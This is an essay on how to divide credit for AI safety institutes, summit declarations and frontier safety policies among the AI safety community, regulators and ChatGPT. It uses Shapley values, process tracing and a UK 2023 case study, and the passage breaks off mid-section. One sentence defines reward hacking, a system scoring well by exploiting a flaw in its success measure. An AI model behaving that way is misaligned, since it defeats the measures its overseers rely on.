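# How much credit the AI safety community deserves for safety measures by governments and firms

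## What is being credited, and to whom?

Since 2023, governments have founded institutes to test advanced AI models, the leading AI companies have published plans for handling dangerous capabilities in their systems, and polls have found growing unease about AI. Some of the people who had warned for years that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe take partial credit for these changes. Sceptics answer that much the same would have happened without them because of regulators, scholars of AI's present-day harms, companies protecting their products and, above all, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The question matters because donors and young researchers choose between AI safety and other causes partly based on what the field has achieved.

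A short version of the dispute took place in April 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a philanthropic movement that tries to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. It began when Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, took back a criticism he had published in Vox in 2015. He had gone to one of the movement's conferences that year expecting a gathering of people who fund malaria nets, and found that most conversations were about AI. He left fearing that the attendees were wasting their talents on a technology that did not exist.

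Matthews now calls that judgement a mistake, and he names three people from the conference whose later work he admires. Chris Olah helped to found Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and more or less founded mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Amanda Askell is responsible for Claude's personality. Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does technical safety research. Matthews has some stake in the matter because he works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the field.

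His main claim is that these people expected AI to matter enormously when most computer scientists did not, and that some of them have since forecast its progress fairly well. But people can foresee an event without affecting it. One commenter granted that the community had been right about the trajectory of AI but doubted that it had changed much. *2001*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had spread the idea of a murderous superintelligence decades earlier, the commenter argued, so the Pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements about AI once language models became good. The commenter also argued that companies would have studied the insides of their models anyway, because customers do not want a black box. Australian government statements about a possible safety institute focused on deepfake pornography and lost jobs, which hardly suggests that fear of extinction lay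 behind it.

The sceptic thinks these outcomes were overdetermined, meaning they would have occurred even if any one of their causes had been absent. The community's but-for credit, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, would then be close to nil. The films are the weakest part of the sceptic's case. They had been around for decades without prompting any government to test a model, so something else led to the policies. That could have been ChatGPT or the community.

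Another commenter defended the community by listing more and better-staffed safety institutes, outside evaluators such as METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own), training programmes that bring people into the field, nonprofit research groups, and a good deal of policy advocacy. The defender conceded that some of this would have happened anyway, but said that some would not, and that earlier is better than later. The last point is a claim to timing credit, the value of an outcome arriving sooner than it otherwise would have. A bystander then pointed out that the list showed only that these things exist, when the sceptic had asked whether they made AI safer and whether they would have existed regardless.

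Even if safety measures would have happened anyway, they might have taken a different form. The forum user evalu accepts that people might have taken up AI safety without its early founders, but imagines that the movement would have chased whatever ideas spread most easily, avoided quarrels with its allies and panicked too much to think. This is conjecture, but a contributor might still deserve credit for influencing what a measure does, such as whether an institute tests for bioweapons knowledge or polices deepfakes.

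### Five outcomes

Most claims of credit attach to one of five developments.

- AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.
- Summit declarations are joint statements by governments. On 1 November 2023 the United States, China and more than twenty other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, could cause catastrophic harm.
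- Frontier safety policies are developers' published plans that link dangerous capabilities in their models to required safeguards. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and for a while people used "RSP" for any such document.
- Alignment techniques are methods for making a model behave as its developers intend. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly; researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017.
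- Public concern shows up in opinion polls. By August 2023 a majority of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they felt more concerned than excited about the spread of AI.

### Where the community begins and ends

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI. Many of them have ties to effective altruism or to rationalist forums such as LessWrong, whose members prize careful reasoning and have argued about AI for well over a decade. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls this view of the field the Catastrophic Conception, and contrasts it with a broader one that includes accidents, misuse and other harms. The question of credit needs the narrower conception, because under the broader one a scholar of biased hiring software also works on AI safety, and it makes little sense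 to ask whether safety people or ethics people caused a given rule.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the narrower field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned their worries into a technical agenda with problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success. The AI professor David Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics thought the field "very fringe" until quite recently. Private donors funded it. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

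MIRI and Redwood Research clearly belong to the AI safety community, but people disagree about whether it includes those working inside companies and governments. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 on AI ethics. Because AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, the study gathered most of its safety papers from a list of 35 organisations and from individual researchers. The list includes MIRI and Redwood, but also OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, the research institute RAND and the UK AI Security Institute. This is sensible for mapping a literature, but using the list to define the community would make the question of credit circular, because the UK institute would belong to the community whose influence its founding is supposed to show.

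The definition of membership matters most for Anthropic's founders. If they are members, the community itself wrote an early and much-imitated frontier safety policy. If they are outsiders, the community at most persuaded a company to write one, and two of Matthews's three examples, Olah and Askell, count as employees of a firm with a product to sell. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, two of the main institutions of effective altruism, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He joined the company in January 2025 to help craft its safety strategy, as Fortune (2025) reported. That was too late to explain a policy from 2023, but it fits a pattern of overlap that Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls challenging to map in full, even though the Amodeis have distanced themselves from the movement.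 The founders would therefore be left out if membership depended on what people call themselves, but probably included if it depended on what worries them.

If the community includes people at Anthropic, it may deserve some credit for the policies of Anthropic's rivals as well as for Anthropic's own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Time in 2023 that he hoped the company's existence "causes other organizations to become more like us", and called this part of its theory of change. But a passage from LessWrong, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), holds that these circles played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and adds, with much uncertainty, that a world without the three would be preferable. The post itself calls the influence remarkable and is much more positive about it. Either way,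 anyone who credits the community with Anthropic's safety policy must also hold it partly responsible for the race that made such a policy necessary.

Crediting the work of safety staff at other developers raises a different difficulty, as Paul Christiano's career shows. He helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR grew. By late 2025 he headed safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's institute. If he counts as a member of the community throughout, he links it to an alignment technique, an outside evaluator and a government body. But OpenAI paid for the work he did there and had its own reasons to use it. Employers can also influence what gets researched. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications,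 and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A safety researcher's convictions may explain why somebody proposed a technique, but they do not explain why the company shipped it.

Some people joined the community late. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, now fit the definition because catastrophic harm has become a main concern of both. Their public warnings in 2023 carried weight because they had spent most of their careers building the technology. Whether the community can claim the effect of those warnings depends on what changed their minds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes his own change of mind in *On being wrong about AI*. He had been sceptical, but during the pandemic he saw the empirical case that a revolution in generative AI was imminent, and he took a two-year post at OpenAI to work out how theoretical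 computer science could help with safety. On his account, progress in the models persuaded him. But he could take a job in AI safety because other people, largely from the community, had already made it a kind of job.

If Hinton and Bengio resemble Aaronson, AI models did much to bring them into the safety community, and people already in it had some influence on what they did next. It seems fairest to classify individuals by their main concern when they acted, and to treat their employers as separate parties with their own interests. By that rule, Anthropic's founders were members of the community in 2023, while the company also answered to investors and customers. Hinton and Bengio count as members from the time of their warnings, but the community should not be credited with their conversion without further evidence.

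Outsiders and critics often rate the community's influence highly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of anti-Blackness in the field, holds that the community's preoccupation with catastrophe shaped the developers' safety frameworks, and objects that these were designed internally rather than through democratic deliberation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues as noting "the outsized policy sway of a relatively small group". Critics have no motive to flatter the community, but they may have a motive to exaggerate an opponent's power. Even if the community did shape what the frameworks cover, it would deserve less credit for that than for causing them to exist.

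### The other candidates

Regulators were at work before ChatGPT. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) reported that expert advice had produced ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and that the EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that future European regulation would be based on them. The paper credits a single "AI community". It lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, beside the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present effects on society. Later writers see two separate movements.

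AI ethics researchers are scholars and advocates who work mainly on present harms of AI, such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and lack of accountability. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that ethics and safety researchers share many concerns, including transparency and inadequate governance, so both groups could have contributed to a rule that requires developers to disclose more.

Even if security agencies have no view on existential risk, they have reason to be interested in a model that might help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen.

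Firms have a commercial reason to adopt many alignment techniques, because they want models that follow instructions and do not embarrass them. They may also profit from warning about AI's dangers. Transformer describes company leaders who warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the dangerous technology first, a practice it calls safety-washing.

The shock of ChatGPT may be the strongest rival explanation for these measures. Four of the five dated lines above fall within a year of its release, and it showed ministers, journalists and voters at about the same time what language models could do. RLHF is the exception, since researchers had published it five years before, and there the order of events favours them. But ChatGPT isn't independent of the community's work. OpenAI trained it with RLHF, and if the LessWrong passage is right about who helped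 create OpenAI, the community was partly responsible for the shock. Dividing credit among causes this connected requires some method, since intuition will tend to favour whichever cause a person already admires.

### From activity to lower risk

A claim of credit for any of these outcomes can fail at any of three steps. People in the community must do something, such as writing a paper, training a researcher or briefing a minister. That work must contribute to a government or company adopting a measure, and the measure must lower the risk of harm.

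The campaign group ControlAI is an example whose results are unusually well counted. Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, describes how the group gets the public's attention with advertisements and politicians' attention with cold emails, then informs them about the danger. In little more than a year, it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 came to support its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence.

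The activity is fairly clear, but "the community" is too broad a category to credit for it, since Alfour complains that others had advised the group to talk about current issues instead. Adoption is less clear. The 112 have endorsed a position, which falls short of passing a law, and an unknown number of them may have been worried before anyone wrote to them. Even if a law passed, it might bind the wrong companies or set a standard that companies already meet.

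Safety work can also increase risk at the final link of the chain. The defender on the Effective Altruism Forum acknowledged this, citing Christiano's reflections on RLHF, a technique that makes models better behaved but also more useful, and so may have sped up the development that the community feared. The defender also admitted that institutes, evaluators and training programmes all sit in the middle of the chain, and thought this reasonable because AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster that anyone could have prevented. That is a fair reason for having no record of averted disasters, but it does not show that a given institute or policy would avert one. An institute can test a model thoroughly, find a dangerous capability and report it, and the developer can release the model anyway.

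## How can credit be divided when several causes were at work?

Suppose that a government founds an AI safety institute whose work is worth 100 units of benefit, leaving aside doubts about whether such institutes lower risk. Regulators and the AI safety community both pushed for it. Regulators alone would have built an institute worth 60, perhaps with fewer staff who knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The community alone would have built something worth 20, perhaps a small testing body funded by donations. These numbers are made up, but they are enough to show that there is more than one correct answer to how much credit the community deserves.

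### But-for credit

The institute was worth 100, but it would have been worth 60 without the community and 20 without the regulators. The community's but-for credit is therefore 40 and the regulators' is 80, which add up to 120, more than the total benefit.

The two groups' separate efforts add up to 80 units, so the other 20 exist only because both took part. Those 20 would disappear if either group left, so each group's but-for credit correctly includes them.

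*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if four organisations are each indispensable to a benefit, each has a but-for impact equal to the whole benefit, and so do the four together. In one of its examples, Victoria hears about effective altruism through Giving What We Can, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, and gives $1 million to charities she would not otherwise have found. Removing either Victoria or Giving What We Can would remove the $1 million, so each has a but-for impact of $1 million. These impacts need not add up to the total, because each comes from a separate thought experiment. The essay calls such cases pervasive in policy advocacy.

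Comparing each figure with its own cost can mislead. Suppose four organisations each spend $500 to reach a donor, who gives $1,000 but would have given nothing without all four. Each can truthfully report that it turned $500 into $1,000, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. A funder who paid for all four because of their reports would lose money.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, divides the total so that the shares always add up. Imagine that the contributors arrive one at a time in a random order, and note how much each adds on arrival. A contributor's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over every possible order. For a set N of n contributors, where v(S) is the value that the members of a coalition S would produce without the others, contributor i receives

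$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The square bracket is what i adds by joining S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

With only two contributors, there are two orders of arrival, each weighted one half. If the community arrives first, it adds 20. If it arrives second, it raises the institute from 60 to 100, adding 40. Its Shapley value is the average, 30. The regulators add 60 if they arrive first and 80 if they arrive second, which averages 70, and the two shares sum to 100.

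In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommended this rule to effective altruists as an improvement on but-for credit. He pointed out that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's shares for two pieces of work add up to their share for the two combined.

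The case for the Shapley value looks strongest when an outcome is overdetermined. If instead either the regulators or the community alone would have built the full institute, worth 100, each gets zero but-for credit because the other would have built it anyway. Nobody then gets credit for the institute, even though it was built. The Shapley value gives them 50 each. Sempere's example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented independently, and for which the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

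The same institute would exist if the community had done nothing, however, so its 50 units of credit do not measure the difference it made. The rule also gives credit to those who did nothing but would have stepped in. In another of Sempere's examples, the Against Malaria Foundation pays $1 million for bed nets. Had it not done so, the British aid department would have paid $500,000, money it could not use for anything else. The foundation's Shapley value is $750,000 and the department's is $250,000, though the department spent nothing. This is a strange result if credit is supposed to reflect what people actually did.

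The same rules apply to blame. Sempere imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first copy does all the damage. But-for blame is zero for each of them, since the other nine would have published the model anyway, whereas the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame. Anyone who prefers Shapley values because they give the community credit for successes that would have happened without it also has to accept that they give it blame for helping to start the leading AI companies, even if others would have started similar ones.

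### Who counts as a contributor

Shapley shares depend on how the actors are grouped. In the earlier example, either the community or the regulators could have built the institute alone. If the community is counted as two groups, say a think tank and a circle of technical researchers, each able to build the institute alone, then the three interchangeable contributors get about 33 of the 100 units each. The community's total share rises from 50 to 67, although no one has done anything different. Counting the regulators as two departments instead would cut the community's share to 33.

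One of Sempere's own examples also depends on how the parties are grouped. An Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity that sends out reminders raises the figure to 35%. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, half of the extra 500,000. If the state is counted as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000. Sempere conceded in a follow-up post that no rule can meet all his conditions and also give the same result however the parties are grouped, because only the Shapley value meets those conditions and it changes with the grouping.

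He also admitted to wanting a rule that would not require him to decide whether Newton's apple was a contributor. ChatGPT raises the same question for safety measures. Suppose the institute needed ChatGPT and also either the regulators or the community. If ChatGPT counts as background, the regulators and the community get 50 each, as before. If it counts as a contributor, it gets 67 and they get 17 each, because the community now adds something only when it arrives after ChatGPT and before the regulators, which happens in one order out of six. Sempere reports the same split for an organisation with one vacancy and two qualified applicants, and suspects that much of the credit for a job goes to whoever created it.

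There seems to be no principled way to decide whether a software release should get a share of the credit. It has no intentions, and people don't thank software. But leaving it out produces shares that look like a full account of why the institute exists when they aren't. Any claim that the community deserves some percentage of the credit should at least come with a list of who and what shares the rest.

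### Credit for arriving early

Often the best guess is that the same thing would have happened later without the community. Suppose an institute does work worth 20 units a year, and an identical one would otherwise have opened 18 months later. The community's timing credit is the value of 18 months' work, or 30 units. It gets no more credit after those 18 months, however long the institute lasts, because the other institute would have been doing the same work.

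The calculation is reliable only if the two institutes would have been identical. The early institute's first 18 months may be worth far more than an average 18 months if it settles on testing methods that other countries copy, or less if it spends them hiring. If the community changed what the institute works on, that difference lasts beyond those months, and a calculation based only on dates leaves it out.

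Some organisations that have to quantify their influence now estimate how much sooner a change happened because of them. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, once asked policy groups how much credit they should take for a change and got answers such as "40%", which its researcher could make little sense of. It did better by asking when the change would have happened if the group had not acted. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, has mostly modelled its effect on a person's career as a speed-up of between half a year and four years. A critic can at least dispute a date by looking for a draft bill or budget line that already existed, whereas it isn't clear what would count as evidence against 40%.

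### Why effects need not add up to 100%

A sceptic might argue that if ChatGPT had a huge effect on AI policy and regulators had a large one, little credit can be left for the safety community. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, made a similar argument in 2023 and then partly took it back.

In a debate over whether RLHF had been replaceable, Christiano's opponent guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano objected that the same reasoning would assign similar sums to OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other causes, which together would explain far more variation in investment than there was. He later conceded that variances should add up to 100% but effect sizes need not.

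Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the size of a typical swing. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, each contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. The total variance is 10,000, so the standard deviation is $100 billion. Added without regard to sign, the separate effects come to $1,000 billion. This is ten times the typical swing because many of the pushes cancel out in any given year. Each cause accounts for 1% of the variance but still moves investment by $10 billion.

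So the sceptic's argument fails as it stands, because the effects of different causes need not add up to a fixed total. But Christiano's arithmetic requires the causes to be independent, and the causes of AI policy mostly were not, since regulators, companies and safety advocates all reacted to ChatGPT and to one another. The arithmetic also suits quantities that vary by degree, such as spending or staff numbers, better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a government founds an institute.

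### Should anyone decide by Shapley values?

Sempere also argued that Shapley values help people choose projects, because those who choose by but-for impact end up doing less good. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and yields 15 units, while Q and R need $1,000 each and yield 10 each. If both give to P, each has a but-for impact of 15, so P looks better to each of them than a separate project worth 10. But P yields only 15 units in total, while Q and R together would yield 20. Alice and Bob would each have a Shapley value of 7.5 for funding P and 10 for funding Q and R separately, so choosing by Shapley value would lead them to the better outcome.

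Toby Ord, a philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, replied that this works only while both decisions are open. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into P, Alice is choosing between 15 units and 10, and a simple application of the Shapley value leads her to choose the 10. Ord suggested treating choices already made as part of the environment and dividing credit only among people who are still deciding. Another commenter thought this was the correct way to compute a Shapley value, not an objection to it. A third disagreed with Ord, arguing that big funders watch each other and adjust from year to year, so a commitment that looks final this year is still open over the longer term.

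A later example on the forum came from the Covid vaccines. Three teams each have an independent 50% chance of success. Each has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed, so their but-for impacts add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. But-for impact therefore makes each team look much less useful than it is. Critics answered that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will go ahead, and that teams with a common goal could agree on how many attempts to make. One critic worked out a case where Shapley values lead to waste. If success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2, the best plan is one or two attempts, with an expected gain of 2. Three attempts have an expected gain of 1. Each team's Shapley value is a third of that gain, so three teams that proceed whenever their Shapley value is above zero will all proceed.

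Donors and young researchers choosing a cause are in Alice's position after Bob has paid, at least with respect to the past. They care about what their own money or work will add, and they can learn little about that from a share of a success that was going to happen anyway. Shapley values are more useful for handing out praise, or for settling who should have paid for what. The vaccine example is relevant to the community's early years, though. Before 2022 nobody knew whether governments would take an interest in advanced AI, so work that looks redundant now may have been sensible insurance then. That would reflect well on the early donors' judgement, but it would not add to what they caused.

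### Finding out what would have happened

Both methods need values for worlds that never existed. The five candidates from the last section (the safety community, regulators, AI ethics researchers, commercial incentives and the shock of ChatGPT) form 32 possible combinations, counting the empty one, and we have observed only the one in which all five were present. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) reach a similar conclusion about charity. They think the Shapley value would in principle give accurate estimates for work whose benefits arrive in lumps, but that it requires far more information than aid evaluators ever have.

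Their point about lumps also applies to policy. In their example, a farmer tries and fails to move a block of hardened magma, so she calls her wife and they move it together. Judged by marginal product, the wife achieved everything. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years, then ended within a generation once enough families had given it up. A law or an institute may likewise follow years of advocacy with no visible result, so that whoever joined last seems to have brought it about alone.

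Political scientists who study single events can use process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case against the evidence that each rival explanation predicts. It does not try to put a number on each cause. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) distinguishes four tests by whether a true claim must pass them and whether passing is enough to establish the claim.

- A hoop test is one that the claim must pass to survive. If the community caused a government to found an institute, somebody in it must have reached the people who decided, and done so before they decided. Passing proves little, since lobbyists of every kind reach officials, but a claim that fails is finished.
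- A smoking-gun test turns on evidence that hardly anything except the claim would explain, such as an internal memo that proposes the institute in wording lifted from a community paper. Passing comes close to settling the matter. Failing does only modest damage, because most influence leaves no memo.
- A straw-in-the-wind test is weak in both directions. A minister's use of the phrase "existential risk" fits the claim, but the minister may have picked it up from a newspaper.
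- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, notes that evaluators rarely have evidence of this kind.

Collier warns against treating the four tests as rigid categories, and in a 2019 addendum he recommends later work that uses Bayesian probability to make them a matter of degree. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a researcher starts with a 25% probability that the community was a cause. A meeting with officials at the right time would be 95% likely if the community was a cause and 50% likely if it was not. Finding that the meeting took place raises the probability only to about 39%, while establishing that it did not cuts the probability to about 3%. A copied memo would turn up 20% of the time if the community was a cause and 1% of the time if it was not. Finding the memo raises the probability from 25%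 to about 87%, and not finding it lowers the probability only to about 21%.

According to the same addendum, the political scientist Sherry Zaks showed that rival explanations need not exclude one another. For example, a memo showing that officials borrowed the community's plan would not be evidence that ChatGPT was unimportant, because ChatGPT may be the reason they wanted a plan at all.

Missing evidence counts most against a claim when the search covered everywhere the evidence could be. The *Process tracing briefing* from TASO, a British centre that evaluates higher education programmes, borrows the example of feeling for loose change in a pocket. Finding none is good evidence that there is none, because the search covers the whole pocket. Similarly, if a meeting isn't on a complete public list of a minister's meetings, that is good evidence that it didn't happen. Finding no mention of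 something in a government's private messages is weaker evidence, because outsiders see only the few that leak or that an inquiry releases. TASO also repeats a warning against "just so" stories, in which a researcher explains away each awkward fact. The more someone has to alter a claim to fit the facts, the more new tests it should have to pass. A researcher could easily weaken "the community caused the institute" to "the community influenced the climate in which the institute arose", which almost no evidence could contradict.

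Even conclusive evidence that officials acted on the community's advice does not show whether, without that advice, they would have acted on someone else's six months later. The evidence for that lies in plans that other people had already begun to draw up, or in what comparable countries did with less advice.

### When the winners keep the score

Much of the evidence about influence comes from the groups that claim it. They know the case best, but they also have a reason to overstate their influence, because their next grant may depend on it. The best-known essay on this problem is Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt's *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (*Stanford Social Innovation Review*, 2011). They observe that many groups will claim to be the decisive force behind a new law, and argue that no successful campaign is the work of a single organisation.

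Funders and the groups they fund can also both claim the same achievement. When a reader raised the issue of double counting on a web page that lists the achievements of effective altruism, its author added a caveat that some of the listed funding, such as grants from Open Philanthropy, had gone to charities also on the list, so certain impacts might appear twice. In AI safety the chain can be longer. A donor funds a fellowship, a careers adviser sends a researcher there for training, and the researcher then joins a ministry and drafts a proposal. The donor, the fellowship and the adviser can each list the proposal as a result, and each may be right that it would not have existed without them.

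Adding up the claims does not reliably catch exaggeration. In the 1990s a staff member at the World Health Organization noticed that the deaths attributed to malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poor country exceeded all the deaths there. That proved an error, because the teams were supposed to assign each death to only one cause. But when each group claims credit for what would not have happened without it, the total can pass 100% even if every claim is true. A total of 300% might mean that some groups exaggerated, or that three groups were each indispensable. Each claim has to be examined separately, by asking what the others would have done without that group.

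Teles and Schmitt also doubt that success is good evidence of skill. American campaigns for health care reform and for a limit on carbon emissions were both expensive and used similar strategies. Health reform passed in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think luck may account for much of the difference. A group that backed the health campaign might describe its methods as proven, even though similar methods failed on climate.

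Teles and Schmitt advise funders to judge a whole portfolio of grants, including the failures, over the longest feasible period, and to judge organisations by their ability to adapt instead of crediting them with particular wins. They would also count benefits to other groups, as when an organisation trains young staff who then leave for more prominent ones. This approach suits a question about an entire community better than one about a single lobby group, because the question concerns the whole portfolio. It would require the community's defenders to count the proposals that governments ignored as well as the institutes and declarations, and to check whether the wins last. Teles and Schmitt contrast airline deregulation, which survived strong initial opposition, with the American tax reform of 1986, which was gradually undone.

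Their method has a weakness that matters especially in a field as small as AI safety. They regard evaluating advocacy as trained judgement, which they say takes a deep feel for the politics of an issue and strong networks of trust among the key players. In AI safety, the people who have both are often members of the community themselves, or have their salaries paid by its main funders, as Dylan Matthews does.

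## Why did Britain found a safety institute and call a summit in 2023?

The British government changed its position on AI within about eight months of 2023 and published something at most steps, which makes Britain a good case for process tracing. In March, ministers regarded human extinction by AI as a remote possibility for officials to monitor. In November, they hosted 27 other countries and the European Union at a summit on the dangers of the most capable models, and launched an institute to test those models.

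### From the white paper to Bletchley Park

On 29 March 2023 the UK government presented *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper setting out planned policy. Ministers asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, and said they did not intend to legislate at first. One of their main worries was that people who distrusted AI would be slow to use it. Existential risk came up in a box about a proposed central team for monitoring risks. The team would watch for "high impact but low probability" dangers, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking.

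The money came next, largely for reasons other than safety. On 24 April, Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. The taskforce would work on large general-purpose systems like the one behind ChatGPT, build British capability, spread the technology through the economy and run pilots in public services. The technology secretary said it would prioritise safety, but mainly so that businesses and the public would trust the systems enough to use them. Jordan Pieters shared the news on the Effective Altruism Forum the next day in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023), and took the primary motive to be economic growth. Pieters did not mention any lobbying for the taskforce by the AI safety community.

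On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also said Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion of safeguards.

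TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that after some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration that put AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It also reports that he got each of them to agree to let his taskforce test their latest models before release.

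The question about the declaration seems to refer to a one-sentence statement that came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting, as IT Brew (2023) reported. Sunak can't have meant the March open letter calling for a pause in AI development, because Fortune (2023) lists Altman among the leading figures who did not sign it. TIME's sources may have merged two conversations, or Sunak may have known of the statement early. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the statement, explained in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had verified signatories by email or personal contact, so some people must have seen the text before the public did. But nobody has published evidence that Sunak was among them.

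If Sunak was reacting to the statement, a nonprofit from the AI safety community deserves credit for prompting the conversation. Otherwise, something else had already put existential risk on the agenda by 24 May, perhaps the executives themselves, his advisers or the newspapers.

The statement did come before the summit was announced. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, justified the plan partly by noting that dozens of experts had compared AI to pandemics and nuclear weapons the week before. It also cited agreement among the G7, Britain's place as third in the world in AI, and its freedom to act quickly after leaving the EU. Eight days is very little time to conceive a summit and clear it with allies, so Sunak had probably been considering one already, and the statement gave him a strong public reason to go ahead.

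Five days later he told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. He announced that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models, but TIME reports that his own staff were still working out what this meant. On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chair of the taskforce. Its remit, set out in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research ahead of economic opportunity. By September ministers had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the UK Parliament's record of a ministerial statement.

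Sunak's speech of 26 October, a week before the summit, went furthest. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, began by calling himself "unashamedly optimistic" about technology. But he then repeated the substance of the May statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) reported. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, thought the nickname "Dr Doom" was fitting. Sunak also said the risks were nothing to lose sleep over, according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*.

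The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the first day governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, and on the second the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. In the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised to examine risks ranging from bias to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI. That wording is close to the "high impact but low probability" of the March white paper. The government's official view of the likelihood of disaster had hardly changed, but it was now willing to spend money on studying the risk.

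### Advisers with ties to effective altruism

In September 2023, Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, the best-known investigation of the people around the taskforce. Clarke found that three of the taskforce's four new partner organisations had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy. METR, then called ARC Evals, was part of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had grants from Open Philanthropy and from a fund set up by the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn. The third partner had started with a grant from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

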